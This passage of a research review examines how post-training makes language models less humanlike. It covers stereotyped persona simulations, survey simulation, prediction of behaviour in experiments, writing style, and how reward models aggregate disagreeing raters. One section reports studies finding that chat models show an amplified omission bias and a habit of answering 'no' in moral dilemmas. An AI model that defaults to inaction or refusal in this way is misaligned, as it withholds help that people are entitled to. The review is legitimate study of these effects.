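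Neither score uses any text written by people, so the scores can't show how often a real member of the group would have brought up their identity. A low score also doesn't rule out stereotypes. Simulated women scored low, but one wrote about how pleased she was with her new vacuum cleaner.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) added the missing human comparison in *Large language models that replace human participants*. They recruited 3,200 people, some to speak for their own group and others to imitate a group they didn't belong to, and compared their answers with those of four models. The models' answers were often closer to the imitations. When the question was what it is like to be a White person in America, they were significantly closer in 23 of 24 combinations of model and measure, compared with 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for nonbinary people. There was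 no such effect when the models judged whether a message was offensive.

The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group and measure. The researchers sorted free-text answers from people and models into five categories. In 100 attempts, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three. When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, it produced nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

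Post-training is a better explanation for this uniformity than cross-entropy training, which Wang and colleagues blame because they say it rewards the more probable output. Cross-entropy is unlikely to be the cause, since it is lowest when a model copies its data faithfully, including the variety. All four models had been through some form of post-training. One had been trained on example answers with the moralising ones removed, and it was too uniform as well. This fits the finding in the Olmo 3 models that SFT alone can remove most of a model's variety.

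### What a label means in the training text

Their explanation for the outsider's perspective is more convincing. Most text doesn't state its author's race, age or disability. Where a text does name a group, the author may well be someone outside it. People also tend to mention a trait when it is unusual or relevant. Someone who begins a sentence with "as a blind person" will probably go on to talk about blindness, though most of what blind people write has nothing to do with it. A model can therefore faithfully copy the text that follows such a phrase and still produce a caricature of blind people. When GPT-4 gave views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to see the crowds at the border.

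If this explanation is right, hinting at an identity should work better than stating it. Wang and colleagues found that using a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" often brought answers closer to those of Black men themselves. Lutz and colleagues found that self-descriptions were less stereotyped when the prompt used a surname, and also when the persona stated its race and gender in reply to interview questions. When told to think of a Hispanic person, one model wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, but it wrote all of them in English when the same information came in an interview.

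Image captions have the same problem. Suppose a collection contains photographs of 80 male and 20 female engineers. The captions label 15 of the women "female engineer" and everyone else "engineer". Of the 85 photographs with the plain caption, 94% show men. A model that copies this collection perfectly will draw men 94% of the time when the prompt is "engineer", although men make up only 80% of the engineers in the photographs.

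*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared the perceived gender of people in images generated by Stable Diffusion with that of people in its training images. According to a summary in *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025), Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender stereotypes, but much, but not all, of the effect disappeared after allowing for the difference between detailed training captions and short, gender-neutral prompts. Roos and colleagues also point out that comparing generated images with real employment statistics can't show whether a model amplified a bias or merely reproduced one in its data.

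### People exaggerate too

Another possible source of caricature is what people believe about one another. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) tested this with inkblots and abstract art, which have no established meaning for any group. They asked 300 people what the images brought to mind. Other people predicted what members of two contrasting groups would say, such as Republicans and Democrats or morning and night people. Two models, GPT-4o mini and an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, did both tasks, with an instruction such as "You are a Republican" when giving their own interpretations.

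The researchers then had a language model guess the group from the words alone. For Republicans and Democrats, with GPT-4o mini as the guesser, it was right this often (50% is chance):

| Who answered | Own interpretation | Prediction of what each group would say |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49% | 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 | 64% | 79% |

People's own answers gave almost no clue to their politics, but their predictions made the parties look different, and the models' predictions made them look even more different. The pattern also held for the other four pairs of groups and with Llama as the guesser. Where the models' first interpretations showed little sign of a group, their predictions often contained quite different ideas, so the models weren't simply enlarging a small difference.

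The guesser wasn't trained on the answers, so it had to rely on its own notion of each group. Its failure with people's interpretations therefore shows that any real differences between the groups didn't match the model's stereotypes, but it doesn't rule out such differences. The instructions also included a false statement that research had found significant differences between the groups, which probably encouraged participants to exaggerate.

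Even so, the experiment suggests why text about groups may describe their members inaccurately. If people exaggerate when they describe others, a model that copies their descriptions accurately will exaggerate too. The wording of the prompt may also matter. The models' answers for the two parties were much closer together when the models were asked to answer as a member than when they were asked to predict what members would say. The survey study by Chen and colleagues asked for predictions.

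On the Pew questions, however, base models showed smaller differences between groups than post-trained models did. If training text were the main cause of the exaggeration, the differences should have been at least as large in base models. The questions covered only economic matters, and a label in the prompt may affect base models less. But the comparison makes it more likely that training text supplies the content of many stereotypes and that post-training strengthens them.

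### Turning up the effect of a label

Many image generators have a setting that deliberately amplifies whatever a prompt adds. These generators, called diffusion models, start from random noise and repeatedly remove some of it. At each step, a network estimates the noise ε in the image x. Classifier-free guidance makes one estimate with the prompt c and another without it, then combines them:

ε_guided = ε(x, no prompt) + w × [ ε(x, c) − ε(x, no prompt) ]

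When the guidance scale w is 1, the generator simply follows its estimate for the prompt. Above 1, it moves further in the direction in which the prompt changed the estimate. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give an idealised interpretation in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, in which the guided distribution is locally proportional to

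P(x) × P(c | x)^w

By Bayes' rule, the probability P(c | x) of a prompt c given an image x is proportional to P(x | c) / P(x), the ratio by which the prompt makes the image more likely. Guidance therefore multiplies the image's ordinary probability by a power of this ratio.

Unlike lowering the temperature, guidance compares each group with the overall average, so it pushes groups apart even when most members of both have the same trait. Suppose people smile in 65% of all portraits, 70% of portraits of nurses and 60% of portraits of lawyers. At a guidance scale of 3, the formula gives about 79% for nurses and 49% for lawyers, so the gap grows from 10 points to 29. As the scale rises further, the share approaches 100% for nurses and 0% for lawyers. Lowering the temperature far enough would instead make everyone smile, because smiling is the more common expression in both groups.

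Real generators only approximate this formula. Roos and colleagues measured the share of generated images that follow an association in the training data, such as male surgeons and female nurses. They expected stronger guidance to increase this share because it tends to pull images towards a typical member of the class. In experiments with small image collections and Stable Diffusion, they changed the sampling settings but not the trained model. Depending on the settings, the images followed the association more or less often than the training data did. Settings other than guidance, such as how much fresh noise the sampler adds at each step, also affected the share.

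Rahman and colleagues note that a correction for demographic bias may work at one guidance scale but fail at another, so they recommend testing image generators over a range of scales.

The survey experiments didn't use guidance, so guidance can't explain their results, but it does suggest a way to test what post-training does. On questions where every group has the same majority answer, strong sharpening should shrink the differences between groups, while anything that amplifies the label's effect should widen them.

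### The case for simulated samples

Simulated surveys can still be useful. Much of the interest in them goes back to Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey participants. According to *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, they found that these "silicon samples" reproduced the answers of subgroups and the relationships among people's demographics, attitudes and reported behaviour. They used a base version of GPT-3, so preference tuning had not narrowed its answers.

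Later studies have used simulated people to reproduce findings from economics and psychology and to predict which experimental treatments would have larger effects. But simulations can be accurate overall and still have large errors for particular groups. The polling firm Verasight reports in its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that simulated samples came within four percentage points of the real result on frequently asked political questions. The average error for subgroups was about 10 points, reaching 30 for the smallest.

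The results a model seems to predict may also have been in its training data. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions before anyone had answered the questions. They gave GPT-4.1 the demographic profiles of 1,271 people who had completed the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, along with each person's answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 new questions as each person. In 2026, 1,161 residents answered the same 22 questions.

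The team asked whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly, using a correlation between the simulated and real rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column shows how well the ranking from one random half of the real respondents matched the ranking from the other half:

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
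| Variance of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Difference between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

This is good evidence that a model can predict which questions will divide some groups, and in which direction. Two statistical predictions based on the 2025 answers ranked the questions by average answer much less accurately, with correlations of about 0.2. The failure on ideology is less informative, because conservatives and liberals differed so little on these mostly local questions that even the real ranking was unreliable.

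A correct ranking doesn't rule out caricature, because a simulation could double every difference between two groups without changing the ranking. Bafna and colleagues found too little variation overall, with an average variance of 0.06 in the simulated answers and 0.10 in the real ones. They sampled at a temperature of 0.3, which probably reduced the variation further. Individual predictions could also be far off. The simulation predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations. In the real data, Black residents kept them open longer, by 0.11 standard deviations.

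Fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey improved the ranking by variance to about 0.44, but the simulated answers still varied too little. Fine-tuning on the 2024 wave also raised the correlation for ideology to 0.54.

Giving a model more information about each person helps in some studies. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which simulated attitudes to retirement, agents given people's earlier survey answers varied more than agents given only demographics, and reproduced an interaction among three variables that the demographic agents missed. But Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* that even simulations based on people's answers to more than 500 questions varied less than the people themselves on 154 of 164 outcomes.

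Simulated people can also be too consistent from one question to the next. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study in which simulated philosophers' views on different questions were more strongly correlated than real philosophers' were. It also cites a statistical model that matched the best simulated respondents using correlations between answers, without a language model.

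The Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, cited in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). The Baltimore study proposes using simulations to choose which questions to include in a questionnaire and then asking people to answer them, which doesn't challenge Pew's policy.

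## Do post-trained models behave like typical people in experiments?

Psychology experiments are a wider test than surveys of whether an assistant still resembles the people whose text it first learned from. They record people's behavior, such as which gamble they choose or how they treat a partner who has just cheated them, as well as what people say about themselves.

### Predicting what each participant did

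*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. The tasks include choices between lotteries, economic games, memory tests and moral dilemmas. Each record is a plain English transcript of one participant's whole session, with the instructions and every response in order. In one example, a participant who had to press E if a word exists in English and R if it doesn't correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but mistakenly rejected "seaplane" too.

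To score a model, the researchers give it the transcript up to each response and take −log of the probability it assigns to the participant's actual response. With natural logarithms, a model that assigns a 99% probability to the participant accepting "seaplane" gets a loss of 4.6 when the participant mistakenly rejects it. A model that assigns a 20% probability to this mistake gets a loss of 1.6. This is the cross-entropy loss used in pretraining, applied only to the participants' responses.

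Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. For each experiment they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between the two models' average losses divided by the standard deviation of the losses, and then averaged d over the experiments. A positive d means that the post-trained model predicts people worse. The last column of the table converts d into the chance that a loss picked at random from the post-trained model is higher than one picked at random from the base model, assuming that both models' losses follow bell curves with the same spread. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

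| Post-trained models | Average d | Chance of a higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on images as well as text | 0.07 | 52% |
| Trained to follow instructions | 0.11 | 53% |
| Trained to reason step by step | 0.14 | 54% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 55% |

The base model predicted better than the post-trained model in almost every direct comparison. The chat format can't explain the difference, because the main test didn't use it. Adding it made the post-trained models' predictions worse.

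These effects are small by a common convention, which counts even a d of 0.2 as small, and nobody could tell the two kinds of model apart from a few predictions. But d is small partly because some responses are much harder to predict than others, which makes the standard deviation large, and small differences in loss add up over a session. Participants in Psych-201 gave about 125 responses each on average. If the standard deviation is 0.3, a d of 0.11 adds 0.033 to the average loss, which lowers the probability of each response by about 3% on average. Over 125 responses, the post-trained model would assign the participant's full session a probability about 60 times lower than the base model would.

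The gap has widened with each generation of Qwen models. The base models also got better at predicting people over those generations, so the post-trained models may have improved more slowly or stayed the same, rather than got worse. The best predictor was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which is from an older generation, but the latest generations have no base models of that size.

Post-training made predictions worse in every domain, most of all in reasoning tasks and in psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have an advantage with language because they model language. In reasoning tasks, people rely on rules of thumb that often give wrong answers, and training a model to answer correctly may overwrite what it had learned about those rules.

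### Different answers, as well as less varied ones

The obvious suspect is the loss of variety, since too much confidence in the most common answer raises the loss.

Binz and colleagues tested this by also measuring accuracy, the share of responses that match the model's top prediction. Sharpening alone leaves the top prediction unchanged, so accuracy should stay the same. But accuracy fell on the experiments with a fixed set of options. Lower randomness therefore can't be the only cause, and post-training must have changed which answer some models give the highest probability.

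Sharpening could still cause much of the extra loss. The accuracy test shows that something else contributes, but not how much. Researchers could separate the two by fitting a temperature to each post-trained model, as they do to repair calibration. Any extra loss that remained at the best temperature would come from changes that sharpening can't produce.

### Personal details add almost nothing

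Psych-201 also records many participants' age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. Binz and colleagues added these details before the transcript as a short interview and measured whether the predictions improved. The effect ranged from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). It was negligible even in developmental experiments, where age is known to affect behaviour.

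The researchers conclude that the result challenges persona prompting as a way to model individuals. However, a persona could add little information in this test. By the fiftieth response, the model has already seen the participant's 49 earlier responses, which probably reveal more about the next one than the participant's age does. A persona might help more when a researcher simulates a new person and has no earlier responses to include. Comparing the persona's effect on the first few responses with its effect on later ones would show whether the earlier responses explain the result.

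### Questions on which people agree

SimBench, the 20-dataset benchmark introduced earlier, seems to contradict these results. The post-trained version of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 27.6 on it, while the base version scored 13.3. Above roughly 10 billion parameters, post-trained models usually scored higher than base models.

For SimBench, Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from their token probabilities, but asked the post-trained models to state what percentage of people would choose each option, because this gave post-trained models much better scores than their own token probabilities did. SimBench therefore measures how well an assistant can describe how a group would answer, while Psych-201 measures how well a model predicts one participant's next move. The experiments on sampling showed that an assistant can do the first fairly well and the second badly.

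Even with this advantage, post-training didn't help on every question. Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of base and post-trained models on questions sorted by the normalised entropy of people's answers, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the options. Where people largely agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew (a correlation of −0.94) and disappeared at an entropy of around 0.8, above which the base models did better.

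For a yes-or-no question, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24. The question on which people split 50, 30 and 20 among three answers has an entropy of 0.94, so it is in the range where post-training does harm.

Sharpening would produce a pattern like this one. Suppose 95% of people say yes, compared with 75% for the base model and 98% for the post-trained model. Post-training has then reduced the distance from people from 0.20 to 0.03. But if 55% of people say yes and the two models say yes 60% and 85% of the time, post-training has increased the distance from 0.05 to 0.30. Hu and colleagues estimated how much of the change in scores came through the models' lower entropy. They put that part at −1.74 points and the rest, which they attribute to better instruction following, at +6.46. This split is a statistical estimate, since they didn't change the models' entropy while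 holding everything else constant.

Scores also depended on the kind of behaviour. The five best models did well on opinion surveys and worse on choices between gambles and on moral dilemmas. They did worst on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs and on ratings of jokes, where they often scored below a uniform guess. Hu and colleagues suspect that training against unpleasant views makes it hard for models to simulate people who hold them.

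### Too accurate and too well behaved

One way post-trained models can differ from typical people is by answering too accurately. In 2023, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai had language models play the participants in four well-known studies. The models reproduced the findings of three. In the fourth, on the wisdom of crowds, people's guesses at obscure facts vary widely, but some models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers far more accurate than a typical person's. The researchers called this "hyper-accuracy distortion".

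A larger study, *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), applies the idea to behavior rather than facts. The researchers compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in games with several rounds. In some games, players bargained over money or a price. In others, a buyer decided whether to trust a seller, or two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. The researchers measured the probability each model gave to a choice such as "accept" and correlated it with what people did.

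| Setting | Base model predicts better | Post-trained model predicts better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 pairs | 22 pairs |
| Games played once | 14 pairs | 57 pairs |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 pairs | 62 pairs |

Shapira and colleagues interpret this as a "normative bias". They argue that post-training teaches a model what people approve of, which predicts behaviour only where people act as they are supposed to. In games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the solution from game theory in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions also correlated with it more strongly than the base models' did (0.41 against 0.28). Over several rounds, people bluff and take revenge, and a model that has learned to predict good conduct misses this. Base models still made better predictions in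 100 of 106 comparisons when the models were instructed to play a selfish character.

The evidence from the one-shot games is good, but there is another explanation for the results of the longer ones. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons to 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4. Norms of fairness apply in every round, but from the second round the model can also see how the game has gone so far, and base models may be better at continuing a pattern in a transcript. Shapira and colleagues leave open which aspect of repeated play matters.

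The same explanation would resolve an apparent conflict with Psych-201, in which post-training made predictions worse for risky choices too. In Psych-201, each choice between lotteries follows a record of the same participant's earlier choices. In the lottery data that Shapira and colleagues used, each problem stands alone, and the target is the share of about 30 people who chose each option.

### Too reluctant to act

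Other experiments found that models show some human biases more strongly than people do. One example is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several language models. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. In thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, following a moral rule conflicted with getting a better outcome. The other nine, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good.

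In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than the participants did. In the other nine, the models were more altruistic. A second study with 474 people and a third with 491, based on everyday conflicts from Reddit, found the same bias towards inaction, as well as a bias towards answering "no".

To tell the two biases apart, a researcher has to ask about the same situation with opposite wordings. Suppose your roommate needs help while you are in a meeting. "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?" should get opposite answers, but the models often answered no to both. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that rewording a question this way shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the models' by 9.8 to 33.7.

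By the same article's figures, the models were more altruistic than people only when the altruistic option meant doing nothing. When it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people, the models chose it 99.25% of the time and people about half the time. When it required action, such as leaving the meeting to help, both chose it about half the time.

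A more recent benchmark shows how much the bias varies between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) contains 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a driver has badly injured a deer. In the first version, a friend waits for the driver's word before putting it down, and in the second, the friend will do so unless the driver objects. A model that says no to speaking up in both versions lets the deer suffer in the first and die in the second. Thirteen models did this in 6% to 55% of scenarios. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model did it less often. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% at 8 billion parameters to 11% at 70 billion.

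These rates are hard to compare with people's. Lee and colleagues tested no human participants, and they selected scenarios on which simulated moral philosophers disagreed. This selection raised the average rate for eight models from 17% to 30%. "No" also means inaction in both versions of every scenario, so the benchmark can't distinguish omission bias from a habit of saying no.

Some post-trained models lean towards intervening instead. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose to intervene in both versions of 23% of the scenarios. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to divert a runaway trolley away from a larger group of people and towards a smaller one. The reasoning model o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time, and GPT-4o said yes 41.5% of the time. The trolley problem is the most famous dilemma in the field, so models may have learned an answer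 to it that doesn't carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

### Can a model be both too rational and too biased?

The two sets of findings are compatible if post-training corrects some human errors and amplifies others, which could happen in at least two ways.

Sharpening is the simpler explanation. A sharpened copy exaggerates the majority's answer, so it is right more often than people are where most people are right, and it nearly always prefers to do nothing where 60% of people do. The first result looks like rationality and the second like bias. Sharpening can't be the whole explanation, though. People hardly show the bias towards "no", so there was little to exaggerate, and the accuracy results from Psych-201 show that post-training also changes which answer is most likely.

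The rest could come from post-training, which rewards answers that raters and developers like. They like correct answers to sums, but for a moral dilemma they may well prefer a cautious answer that doesn't recommend harming anybody. A model that learned this caution would look like a person with a severe omission bias, without having copied that bias from people.

Cheung and colleagues' fourth study supports this reading. As Dolan describes it, they compared three versions of Llama 3.1, and the chat version showed both biases strongly, while the base model didn't. If fine-tuning had only amplified a bias learned from human text, the base model should have had a milder form of it. But the comparison covers only one model family and doesn't identify which part of the fine-tuning was responsible. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same preference data, except that one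 copy's data would leave out the pairs in which the rejected answer recommends something harmful.

On either account, a post-trained model does not behave like a typical participant. We can guess how it will differ by comparing what most people do in the situation with what a rater would want an assistant to say. When these agree, as in many simple one-off choices, the model may predict people well, but with too little variety. If they differ, the model will probably lean towards what the rater would want.

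### Writing that sounds like an assistant

Prose style shows the same kind of shift. In a study summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), Reinhart and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human texts and had them write the next 500. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, such as "the improvement of" instead of "improving", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often as people. Llama base models wrote more like people than their instruction-tuned versions did.

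Sharpening can't easily explain a factor of 100. If people continue "the tension was" with "palpable" 30% of the time, a model that always does so only raises the rate about three times. The rest of the increase must come from the model choosing to write about tension more often.

Models also bring this style to other people's writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays that people wrote alone. Even when the researchers asked for minimal edits to existing essays, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%, which made the writing more formal and less personal. When people revised the essays themselves, the shares of such word types typically changed by less than 5%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found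 that scientific text from models had more negations and adverbial clauses, and fewer dates.

*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compares how base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human openings, to find out when the style arises. The texts ranged from news articles to fiction, and the researchers kept only continuations about as long as the human original. Pangram, the most accurate AI-text detector they tried, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. The researchers also checked the continuations for word sequences that occur in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations shared the most with that collection, followed by the base models' and then the post-trained models'.

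The style therefore comes mostly from post-training. The detector result doesn't show that base models write like people, since a detector that learned to recognise chatbots may miss machine text that doesn't sound like a chatbot. The researchers also discarded base-model texts that had broken down into nonsense or repetition. The comparison doesn't separate the stages of post-training either. The best clue to which stage is responsible is the earlier finding that models' short stories became more predictable almost entirely during SFT.

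Anand and colleagues then looked for the style inside the models. They subtracted the base model's average internal activations from the post-trained model's and removed the resulting direction while the post-trained model was writing. In eight of 11 models, the share of texts that Pangram flagged fell by 73 to 98 percentage points. It fell by less than six points in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant and one version of Tulu 3, so a single direction doesn't always account for the style.

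As with predictions of behaviour, newer models seem to resemble people less than older ones do. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compared news text by two generations of models with journalism from the same periods. The instruction-tuned models of 2025 wrote longer sentences than the older models and varied their grammar and vocabulary less, while the journalists' range of grammar and vocabulary stayed stable.

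### Training a model on experiments

Centaur shows that training after pretraining doesn't always move a model away from people. It is a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 has transcripts from about 60,000 participants, and Centaur was trained to predict what they did. This was imitation training again, but on behaviour in experiments instead of web text or model answers.

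Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments in Psych-201 that it had not been trained on. Its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28, twice the size of the loss from reasoning training. The standard error was 0.10, so the plausible range is roughly 0.08 to 0.48. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because the new transcripts follow the same conventions as the training transcripts. But Centaur also did well on a test that its makers didn't design. In Cheung and colleagues' fourth study, it showed neither the strong omission bias nor the bias towards "no" that the chat version of the same model had.

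On SimBench, which consists largely of surveys, Centaur improved on its base model but scored only 8.5, against 16.6 for the instruction-tuned Llama. The two models gained on different questions. Instruction tuning helped on questions where people agree, while Centaur kept the base model's ability to match people on questions where they disagree. Hu and colleagues expect that the best simulators will have to combine both strengths, and they mention averaging the weights of differently trained models as a possible method.

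## Whose preferences does a model learn when people disagree?

Preference tuning trains a model towards what raters like, but raters often want different things. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of judgements on chatbot answers. Developers usually still fit one reward to everybody's judgements. The fitting method then determines how much each person's preference counts, often without anyone having thought about it.

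### Fitting one reward to many raters

Developers typically fit the reward with the Bradley–Terry model, used earlier in the test for typicality bias. It puts the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at 1 / (1 + exp(r(b) − r(a))). If the rewards are equal, the model predicts an even split. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it predicts that 73% of raters choose that answer. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices. With only two answers, the best fit reproduces the raters' shares exactly. If 60 of 100 people prefer X to Y, the reward for X ends up ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the reward for Y. The gap would be the same for a single person who slightly prefers X and picks Y by mistake 40% of the time.

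With three or more answers, a single set of rewards often can't reproduce all the shares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted rewards then rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. An answer's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the other answers. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A:

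| Answer | Preferred to the others by | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (to B), 60% (to C) | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% (to A), 100% (to C) | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% (to A), 0% (to B) | 20% | −1.24 |

B gets the highest reward. The rewards predict that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the rewards put answers in the same order as their Borda counts. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its real one. For B, the predicted rates of 58% and 82% average 70%, as do the real rates of 40% and 100%. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so ranking answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by Borda count. The proof assumes that every pair is compared equally often and that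 each answer can have any reward.

Many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair of answers to a majority vote. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many pairwise votes they win. A wins both of its votes, so it now comes first.

Borda counts favour answers that most people find acceptable, which may be good, but they also depend on which other answers were in the comparison. Suppose A beats B by 60 to 40. Adding C, a slightly worse wording of B, makes B win. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

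Real reward models also can't set each reward freely, because they compute all rewards with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that a model limited in this way can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second.

### How much people care

Suppose 60 people each gain 1 if the model answers X, and 40 each gain 10 if it answers Y. The average gain across all 100 people is 0.6 for X and 4 for Y. If everyone always picks the answer that is better for them, 60% choose X, so X gets the higher reward.

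Processing these comparisons differently can't fix this, because they would look the same if the 40 people gained only 1 from Y, and X would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit, even from unlimited comparisons of this kind. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on the users' judgements makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

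The two rankings agree in some cases, such as when people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer. It may also be wrong to always favor strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

People who barely care also tend to choose less consistently, so their choices reveal something about how much they care. Suppose each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in gain multiplied by a number s that sets how reliably people pick what is better for them. If s is 1, the 60 people choose X only 73% of the time, while the 40 almost always choose Y. X then wins 44% of comparisons, and Y gets the higher reward. If s is 3, X wins 57% and gets the higher reward again. So the more reliably people choose what they prefer, the less their choices show about how much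 they care.

### How far the result can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They define distortion as the highest average benefit that any model could achieve, divided by the average benefit of the trained model, in the worst case over all possible populations. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and choices follow the noisy model just described. If each person makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

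(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible answers. At an s of 5, this is about 2.5, so even the best method could deliver only 40% of the achievable benefit.

A population similar to the one in their proof shows why. Suppose 20% of people gain 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other, while the other 80% gain 0.1 from every answer except the special one. When s is 5, the minority choose the special answer 99% of the time and the majority reject it 62% of the time, so it wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, like every other answer. The data therefore doesn't distinguish it from the others, even though its average benefit is 0.2 and theirs is 0.08.

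Ordinary RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If there is no limit on how far the tuned model can move from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about s when s is large, roughly twice the minimum. With a limit, distortion can grow exponentially with s. In the example behind this result, the rewards fit common comparisons well at the expense of rare ones, and the limit can leave the tuned model choosing between two answers that raters seldom compared directly. The example requires comparisons drawn from a very different mix of answers than the reference model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two mixes match, and their bounds describe worst cases rather than any deployed model.

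They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't fit a reward, achieves the minimum. It looks for a distribution of answers that no other allowed distribution would beat in more than half of comparisons. This helps when majority preferences form a cycle. If a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. Nash learning then gives each answer a third of the time. But if one answer beats all the others and no penalty constrains the model, Nash learning returns only that answer. For example, if 60 people prefer X and 40 prefer Y, it always answers X.

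### How optimisation enlarges a majority

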